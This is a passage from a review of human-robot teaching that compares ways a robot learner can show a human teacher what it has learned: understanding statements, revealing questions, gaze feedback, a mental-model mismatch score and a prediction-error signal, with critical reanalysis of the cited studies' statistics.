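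The comparison was fair to the learner that chose its own pairs in how it picked questions. It always asked the one that split its belief most evenly, and no question is more informative when answers are error-free. But it started with no prior knowledge, and a robot can often start with some. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the robot first sees some demonstrations and works out which features the person attended to and which they neglected. It keeps what it learned about the former, treats the latter as unknown, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. Each answer still gives it at most one bit, but it has less left to learn. In simulation, this method gave results up to 30.8% better than the standard one when the robot could ask only a few questions.

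That study also argues against asking the teacher for more demonstrations. People neglect some features because they can't attend to everything at once, so more demonstrations would burden someone who has already struggled. The study's robot instead asks about the neglected features and tells the person which ones to look at when answering. In a user study, the robot learned the person's preferences significantly better with either change, and each made the other more effective.

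### People teaching with a simulated partner

Unlike a person at the table, the simulated teachers know the exact weights and can score many pairs before choosing one. Adults seem to prefer informative examples when they teach, but *What Makes a Good Example?* (2026), a study in which people picked one to three examples of a category for a learner, notes that researchers have not systematically compared the goals teachers might have. Mirenzi and Admoni therefore needed to find out whether people can use the statements at all.

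In one study, 101 people taught a learner how to arrange objects on a table, taking turns with a simulated co-teacher. The co-teacher always knew what the learner believed, so only the participant's model of the learner could go out of date. Each participant taught with no statements, with mean statements and with ToM-2 statements.

By the end, the learner was better aligned with the true reward after ToM-2 statements than after no statements (d = 0.30) or mean statements (d = 0.24). Both effects are small. If d is the paired kind used for the card game, about 62% of people would get a better result with ToM-2 statements than with no statements, and about 59% would get a better result than with mean statements, where 50% would mean no difference.

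Because the final alignment also reflects what the co-teacher taught, Mirenzi and Admoni isolated the participants' contribution by measuring how much each person reduced the learner's regret in their own rounds. Regret is the reward the learner would lose by setting the table using its current belief instead of the true weights. Participants reduced regret more with ToM-2 statements than with no statements (d = 0.24), but ToM-2 and mean statements did not differ significantly (d = 0.07). With 101 participants, the 95% confidence interval for the second effect is about −0.13 to 0.27, so ToM-2 statements could have a small advantage over mean statements, but probably not a medium one.

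This weakens the case for modeling the teacher, because the learner can make a mean statement without knowing anything about her. If people teach equally well after either kind of statement, they may benefit just from seeing what the learner believes. Final alignment was higher with ToM-2 statements than with mean ones, but some of that difference could have arisen in the co-teacher's rounds. The co-teacher chose each pair to suit the learner's current beliefs, including what the participant had just taught it. The regret removed in a person's own rounds measures more directly how well that person taught.

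Mean statements may also suit people better than they suit simulated teachers. A mean statement summarizes what the learner believes, so a person can read it as a rough picture of the table the learner has in mind. A ToM-2 statement targets one teacher's error, and the pair that corrects it most efficiently may differ in several features at once. A simulated teacher can update its model exactly from such a pair, but a person has to work out what the learner is trying to show her. The study did not test this explanation.

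Participants also went through two blocks in which the learner chose the questions, but Mirenzi and Admoni did not analyze those blocks. The largest difference in the simulation, between teaching a learner and answering its questions, is therefore untested with people. Teachers might prefer answering questions even if the robot learned more slowly, since in Hu and colleagues' experiment the robot's questions relieved people of watching for gaps in its knowledge.

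Participants also rated how mentally demanding the teaching was, but the paper gives no result for this rating. The human study is therefore evidence of slightly more informative teaching, but not of any change or lack of change in mental effort. It also doesn't show that people needed fewer rounds, because it compared how well the learner was aligned at the end, not how long that took.

### When a statement does not sink in

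The ledger is exact only if teachers never choose the wrong option. If the learner allows for a 10% chance of error, a pair that splits its belief evenly gives 0.53 bits instead of 1, and the learner never rules anything out completely. No useful statement would then satisfy the rule that it must remove nothing from the learner's own belief, so the learner would have to tolerate small conflicts. Keeping the exact rule is also risky with human teachers, because a learner that discards everything on the wrong side of each slice can permanently lose the true reward after one careless choice by the teacher.

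The ledger also requires the teacher's region to contain the learner's, which it does if her model is wrong only because she missed some lessons. The biased teachers that Callaghan and colleagues describe can make the opposite mistake and think the learner has ruled out a reward that it still considers. Her region could then be smaller than the learner's, and the formula would give a negative drift even though she was badly mistaken.

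When the teachers are people, the most doubtful assumption is that they absorb every statement. After each statement, the learner updates its estimate of the teacher's model as if she had applied the statement exactly. If the teacher on the half-circle barely glances at the ToM-2 statement, her model still runs from 0° to 180°, but the learner now estimates that it stops at 45°. The learner therefore estimates zero drift when the actual drift is 2 bits, so it has no reason to repeat the statement, and she goes on to teach a lesson it has already had.

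The learner could detect the problem from a redundant pair, because a teacher who had missed the statement would be likely to give one. Callaghan and colleagues' learner uses its teacher's cards this way to infer how she is thinking. Mirenzi and Admoni's learner does not, so its estimate is what Brooks and Szafir call open-loop.

Such an error could cancel the benefit of having a model. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a review of how programs learn from people's corrections, warns that learners that reason about their teacher can lose their advantage if the teacher doesn't behave as the learner assumes. In the simulation, the learner's estimate of the teachers' models was correct by construction, and ToM-2 statements clearly outperformed mean statements. When people did the teaching, the estimate could be wrong, and the difference in what they taught was too small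 to detect.

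## Other ways to show a teacher what a robot has learned

An understanding statement takes some of the teacher's time, and it can address a belief she doesn't hold if the robot has misjudged what she thinks. Researchers have also tried to show teachers what a robot has learned through the questions it asks, the direction it looks in, a score after each example, and a signal taken straight from the learning algorithm. Most of these methods don't model what the teacher thinks the robot knows. A method takes teachers' beliefs into account only if it can send different signals to two teachers watching the same robot, one who thinks it has learned the task and one who thinks it has learned nothing.

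### Questions that mislead and questions that reveal

*Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot arm that is learning to put away dishes. Its owner wants it to stack them and to carry them close to the table, so they won't break if they fall. The robot shows her two ways of doing the job and asks which she prefers. After a few answers, it is sure that it should stack the dishes but unsure how high to carry them.

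If the robot cares only about learning, its best question may contrast a low path that stacks the dishes with a high path that doesn't. Her answer would tell it a lot about height. But one of the options leaves the dishes unstacked, so she concludes that the robot hasn't learned to stack them. Other questions would give her a better idea of what it knows:

| Kind of question | First option | Second option | What the robot learns about height | What the owner concludes |
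| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Informative | Stays low and stacks | Stays high and doesn't stack | A lot | It is unsure about height and stacking |
| Revealing | Goes from low to high and stacks | Goes from high to low and stacks | Nothing, because the average height is the same | It is unsure only about height |
| Both | Stays low and stacks | Starts high, then comes down and stacks | A lot | It is unsure only about height |

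To find a question of the third kind, the robot has to predict what the owner will conclude. It describes its own learning with two numbers for each feature of the task: the average value the feature would have if the robot did the job now, and the spread around that average. In the example, the distance between the dishes and the stack might have an average of 0 and a spread of 0, while height has an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.3. The robot describes each question in the same way, using the options it shows. It then assumes that the owner expects its questions to resemble what it has learned:

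P(question | what the robot has learned) ∝ e^(−squared distance between the two descriptions)

Suppose the owner considers two possibilities, that the robot knows it should stack the dishes or that it has no idea. In the second case, the distance from the stack has an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.5. A question with one option at 0 and the other at 1 has the same average and spread. Its squared distance from the first case is 0.5² + 0.5², or 0.5, so it is 0.61 times as likely to come from a robot that knows about stacking as from one that has no idea. If the owner starts out undecided, three such questions lower her belief that the robot knows from 0.5 to 0.18. Three questions in which both options stack the dishes would raise it to 0.82.

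In the model, the teacher remembers only the last few questions and thinks the robot learns nothing while asking them. The second assumption is odd, since the robot asks questions in order to learn, but it simplifies the calculation, which then doesn't need her answers.

The robot picks the question with the highest total of two terms:

score = expected information gain + λ × owner's belief in what the robot has actually learned

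The robot asks purely informative questions when λ is 0 and purely revealing ones when λ is very large. Habibian and colleagues suggest starting at 1. They prove that if the owner's preferences stay fixed and her answers are consistent, the first term shrinks toward zero as the robot learns. The robot therefore starts with questions that mainly help it learn and moves toward questions that mainly show the owner what it has learned.

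In simulations with 100 artificial users, this combination taught the robot as quickly as purely informative questions and revealed as much about its learning as purely revealing ones. Random questions revealed as much as purely informative ones and taught the robot almost as much as purely revealing ones. Users had to remember about three questions to follow the robot's progress. If they remembered only the latest one, their picture of the robot never improved. The artificial users interpreted questions exactly as the robot's model assumed, so testing the model required real people.

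### Whether people understand the questions

Habibian and colleagues first asked 50 people online to watch a robot arm ask revealing questions about its height, its distance from a ball and whether it should finish above a bowl. After each set of three questions, participants rated how well the robot understood each preference. They correctly identified what the robot was unsure about, whether that was height alone or height and the ball (p < .001). The survey included only revealing questions, so it shows that people can interpret them but not that other questions are harder to interpret.

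Two in-person studies made that comparison, with ten participants each. In the first, people answered eight questions in each of three tasks. They rated the combined questions as easier to answer, more revealing and more focused than purely informative ones, but their ratings of how well the robot learned did not differ significantly (p = .233). These p-values deserve some caution because the researchers seem to have counted several ratings from the same person as independent. The tests have 78 error degrees of freedom, but one score per person for each method would give nine.

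The second study tested whether people could tell from the robot's questions what it had learned. In a sorting task, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up but let it learn where to put the cup. After 12 combined questions, participants recognized that the robot had learned the shelf and the position but not the cup, whereas after 12 informative questions they were unsure about all three.

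In a dish-stacking task, participants could stop whenever they thought the robot was ready, which it usually was after two to four questions. With combined questions, people stopped after about six. With informative questions, they answered all 12 without feeling confident enough to stop. Combined questions therefore saved about six teaching steps, and could have saved more if the session had not ended at 12. The robot chose all the questions, so the saving came from people knowing when to stop, and the study can't show whether revealing questions help people choose better examples of their own.

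Some participants in the first in-person study didn't know which part of a question to focus on, such as when one option had the right height and the other stacked the dishes correctly. A follow-up survey of 50 people found no significant difference in understanding between questions that varied several features at once and questions that varied one at a time (p = .66). Habibian and colleagues therefore suspect that a question can vary several features when it is meant to show what the robot has learned, but should vary only one when it is meant to get an answer.

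In *Asking Smarter Questions*, a later paper, the robot tells people which features to look at, which also shows them what it is still unsure about. Callaghan and colleagues took their distinction between seeking and revealing information from the 2021 work. Mirenzi and Admoni call it the closest work to their own. The main difference is that their teacher chooses the examples, so the learner's statements don't also have to gather information.

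### Looking where the object should go

Two years before the work on revealing questions, *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* proposed a signal that doesn't interrupt the teacher. The teacher shows a robot how to sort objects into bins by demonstrating. When she picks up an object, the robot indicates the bin where it expects her to put it, for example by looking at it. To predict the bin, the robot adds up the probabilities it gives to all the rules that send the object to each bin. It moves more slowly when it is less sure. For example, if rules with a total probability of 0.7 send the object to the first bin, and the robot assumes the teacher makes no mistakes, it turns to look at that bin at 70% of its top speed.

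The researchers first tested this on simulated teachers. A teacher who already had a perfect picture of the learner would gain nothing from feedback, so they gave the learners one of three properties that the teacher might not expect:

- A biased learner started out strongly favoring one rule.
- A learner with a missing feature ignored one of the features that determined where objects belonged.
- A learner with separate rules for each bin could not learn a general rule about how objects and bins match, such as "put each object in the bin of the same color".

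Feedback helped teachers choose better examples only for the biased learner. That learner could still reach the right rule, so a teacher who noticed the bias could pick examples that corrected it. The other two learners searched a set of rules that didn't include the right one. No example could add it, so feedback could only help their teachers realize this.

The most capable simulated teacher quickly worked out which kind of learner it had, but the researchers had put the correct kind on its list of possibilities.

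In an online study, 87 people taught a virtual learner that moved toward its chosen bin. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects in an outer ring belonged in the bin with the same shape. Some learners started with no preference, some strongly favored the nearest bin, and some could not see shape. Everyone taught first without feedback and then with it.

The results were similar to those of the simulation. Feedback helped the biased learner, and its teachers showed it more objects from the outer ring, where it had trouble. Feedback made no difference to how well the learner with no preference did. The learner that couldn't see shape did worse when it gave feedback, and people used more examples. They kept trying to teach it the shape rule until they realized it couldn't learn it. The session with feedback always came second, so practice could explain some of the improvement,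 but it can't easily explain why one learner improved and another got worse.

So better information about a learner can add steps to the teaching. A teacher who sees a mistake she would otherwise have missed will try to correct it, and she can't tell from the robot's guess about the next object that the attempt is hopeless.

The researchers then tried gaze with a physical robot, a PR2, and 17 students. They used only the biased learner and didn't explain what the gaze meant. Nine students realized that it reflected the rule the robot had inferred. The others thought the robot was looking at where the object had come from, or nodding to acknowledge the example. Feedback improved the learner's performance only for the nine who understood it, and had no significant effect on the number of examples in either group. Almost nobody noticed that the speed of the head movement varied. A one-sentence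 explanation might have helped the other eight, and would be easy to add to a household robot.

### Comparing what the teacher meant with what the robot learned

A teacher can watch a robot learn and still not know whether it learned what she meant to teach. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, cite the earlier study of gaze as evidence that feedback can improve a teacher's understanding of the robot. Their feedback method also takes the teacher's intention into account.

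People taught a virtual robot to solve a puzzle like sudoku, with tokens of different colors, shapes and sizes. In each round, they showed it three tokens and typed, in up to ten words, what they were trying to teach. They could teach "blue" with three blue tokens, or "unique colors" with three tokens of different colors. The robot learned only from the tokens. A language model, ChatGPT 4 Turbo, matched the typed intention to a list of concepts, and a separate "supervisor" on the screen compared the matches with what the robot had learned. The researchers added the supervisor so that people wouldn't think the robot could read what they typed.

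The Mental Model Mismatch score for each round is:

score = 1 − (intended concepts that the robot learned ÷ all concepts that the robot learned)

A score of 0 means a perfect match, and 1 means that nothing matches or the robot learned nothing. This formula does not fit one of the researchers' own examples. The teacher wants to show different shapes and colors, but two of her three tokens are circles, so the robot learns only "unique colors". Everything it learned was intended, so the formula gives 1 − 1/1, or 0. Richter and colleagues give the score as 0.5 and call it a partial match. Dividing by the two concepts the teacher intended, instead of the one the robot learned, gives 0.5.

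The two versions respond to different mistakes:

| Teacher intends | Robot learns | Score from the printed formula | Score if divided by intended concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unique colors | Unique colors | 0 | 0 |
| Unique colors and shapes | Unique colors | 0 | 0.5 |
| Unique colors | Unique colors and shapes | 0.5 | 0 |
| Large | Small | 1 | 1 |

The printed formula gives a perfect score to a teacher who tries to teach two things and succeeds with only one, so she may wrongly conclude that the robot has learned both. The other version tells her that something is missing, but not whether she also taught something by accident. It is unclear which version the participants saw.

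The feedback also depended on the average of all the rounds so far, so each new round affected it less as the session went on. If a teacher has averaged 0.8 over 19 rounds, a perfect 20th round lowers the average only to 0.76, and she could easily miss that her latest example worked.

The study had 150 participants in three groups of 50, and each person had up to 25 rounds. One group got feedback based on the mismatch score, one was told only whether the robot had learned anything, and one got no feedback from the supervisor. All three groups typed their intentions and saw the robot attempt the puzzle every five rounds.

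| Measure | Mismatch score | Told whether it learned | No supervisor feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average final teaching score, out of 13 | 10.52 | 9.54 | 8.88 |
| "I have a correct mental model" of how it learns (1–5) | 2.06 | 2.24 | 2.28 |
| "I know how the supervisor's score is calculated" (1–5) | 1.78 | 2.24 | – |
| "I was frustrated" (1–5) | 4.56 | 4.28 | 4.48 |

The mismatch score clearly beat no feedback (p = .0032), but its advantage over the simpler feedback is much less certain. Richter and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect a difference in only one direction, and the result barely reached significance (t = 1.66). A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.10. The difference is about a third of a standard deviation, so it could be worthwhile if it holds up in a larger study.

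They also conclude that people came to understand the robot better. Their main evidence is that those with the mismatch score taught concepts faster. After positive feedback, for example, 54% of this group taught the robot something in the next round, compared with 47% of the group with simpler feedback. But the first group got positive feedback only when they had taught what they meant to, while the second could get it by accident. People who teach what they mean to are more likely to succeed again whatever feedback they get. As Richter and colleagues acknowledge, participants with the mismatch score also didn't report understanding the robot better. All three groups were very frustrated. The study is some evidence that the score made teaching more effective, but not that it made teaching less frustrating.

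### A signal for learning that nobody can see

The first three methods show what a robot has learned, while the Insight signal that Hilpert and colleagues propose shows that it is learning. They chose this signal because observers often mistake a robot's exploration for a failure to learn.

Insight uses the robot's prediction error, which is the part in brackets in the update for the cleaning robot:

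prediction error = reward + 0.95 × best value available next − old value

The robot averages the size of this error over its last five moves, ignoring whether it was positive or negative:

Insight = (|error 1| + |error 2| + |error 3| + |error 4| + |error 5|) ÷ 5

If every value starts at zero, the first trip to the exit gives an error of 1 on the last move and 0 on the others, so Insight is 0.2. On a second trip along the same route, the error on the last move falls to 0.9, and the move before it now has an error of 0.095. Insight is still about 0.2, although the robot behaved the same way both times. As the robot repeats the route, the errors near the exit shrink and errors appear closer to the start. In the simulation, the peak of the signal moved back along the route in this way. A teacher who could see the signal would know that the robot was still learning from a route it seemed to have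 mastered.

Hilpert and colleagues suggest reading the signal together with the robot's behavior. When the signal is weak, the teacher can stop if the robot is doing what she wants. If the robot is doing something else, she should step in, because it is unlikely to correct itself.

The signal doesn't show whether a surprise was good or bad, because the robot learns from both. In the simulation, the strongest average signal came from breaking vases. The robot learned to avoid them, so it hit them too rarely for its predictions to settle, and each accident still surprised it. Hilpert and colleagues compare this to trauma, though they say not to take the word literally. A teacher who expects a strong signal to mean progress could misread it.

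A large prediction error also doesn't always mean there is more to learn. Suppose a move earns a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. The robot's estimate settles near 0.5, and the error stays at about 0.5 on every attempt. Insight would remain high even though the robot had learned all it could. This problem didn't arise in the simulated room, where the rewards were fixed.

Hilpert and colleagues tested Insight in five simulated runs of 300 attempts each. After an early peak, the signal mostly faded as the robot's behavior settled, which shows that it tracks changes inside the robot. They leave open whether teachers would understand the signal or teach any differently, which would take experiments with people to test.

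### Which signals depend on the teacher's beliefs

Two teachers with different beliefs about the same robot would get different signals from some of these methods but not from others:

| Method | What the robot or program uses | Does the signal change with what this teacher believes? | Tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revealing questions | The robot's belief and a model of what its recent questions have led the teacher to think | Yes, as far as her beliefs come from those questions | Simulation, two online surveys of 50, two in-person studies of 10 |
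| Nonverbal feedback | The robot's belief and the object the teacher picks up | No | Simulation, 87 people online, 17 in person |
| Mismatch score | What the robot learned and what the teacher said she intended | No, though it changes with her stated intention | 150 people online |
| Insight | The robot's last five prediction errors | No | Simulation only |

Choosing revealing questions is second-order reasoning, though Habibian and colleagues don't use the term. Their robot estimates what a person believes about what it has learned, and chooses questions that make this belief more accurate. It can also make up for earlier misleading questions. Suppose it has learned a carrying height of 0.5, but its last two questions showed heights averaging 0.7. If the owner remembers three questions and started with no expectations, the model predicts that her best guess will be the average of all three.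 The most revealing third question would show an average height of 0.1, to bring her guess back to 0.5. A robot that only displayed its own state would show 0.5 regardless of what it had asked before.

But the robot estimates her belief only from the questions it asks, so it won't know if she looked away during one. Its estimate is open-loop, like that of Mirenzi and Admoni's learner.

The mismatch score is based on what the teacher wants the robot to learn, not on what she thinks it has already learned. Suppose she teaches "blue" a second time because she missed the first lesson. If the program counts only new concepts, the robot learns nothing this time and the score is 1. She could easily conclude that the robot still doesn't know blue, even though it learned it the first time.

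Insight's designers picked a common misunderstanding among teachers and built a signal to correct it, so the robot doesn't have to model what each teacher believes. This could help many teachers with very little effort, but someone who already understands how the robot learns gets the same signal as someone who thinks the robot is broken.

### When a plain report is enough

A plain report describes the learner's state without considering what the teacher already believes. If she reads, understands and believes all of it, it will correct her whatever mistake she was making before. The dish-stacking robot could say, "I know I should stack the dishes, but I'm unsure how high to carry them." This would correct a teacher who thought the robot knew nothing as well as one who thought it knew everything. With so few features, the robot has little reason to work out which mistake she is making.

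A model of the teacher is more useful when the robot has to leave things out. Suppose there are ten features, the teacher is wrong about one of them, and the robot can mention only one per turn. If the robot goes through them in random order, it takes 5.5 turns on average to reach the right one, but with an accurate model of the teacher it takes one. With only two features, random order takes 1.5 turns on average, so an accurate model saves only half a turn.

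A robot can use its gaze to report what it has learned, and it can choose what to report without knowing what its teacher believes. When Monday's teacher reaches for the mug, she shows what she is about to teach, so the robot can look at the spot behind the plate. She sees that it has already learned this and can teach something else. However, a glance at the mug's place can't remind her about the forks if she hasn't thought of teaching them. It also doesn't help if she mistakes it for a nod, as some of the students did.

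Mirenzi and Admoni's comparison of mean statements with ToM-2 statements is the closest test of a plain report against a nested model. Their human study used only nine features, three each for a fork, a knife and a cup. In simulation, mean statements had still helped with ten features, so they had a good chance of doing well with nine. Participants also had to put each statement into their own words, or say they weren't sure, before they could continue. This made statements harder to ignore than they would be at home. These conditions may help explain why ToM-2 statements had only a small advantage in the final result and no clear advantage in participants' own teaching. The advantage might be larger in a task with more features, where people can't easily keep track of them all.

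Callaghan and colleagues' comparison is less direct, because their ToM-0 learners chose remarks to get information rather than to sum up what they knew. Learners that summarized what they had already ruled out might have been a stronger baseline.

Researchers compared revealing questions with informative ones but did not test having the robot simply say what it had learned. A robot could ask its most informative question and add, "I already know I should stack the dishes." If people then recognized what it had learned as well as they do with revealing questions, the robot could keep asking the questions that taught it most, and it wouldn't need to model what its questions imply.
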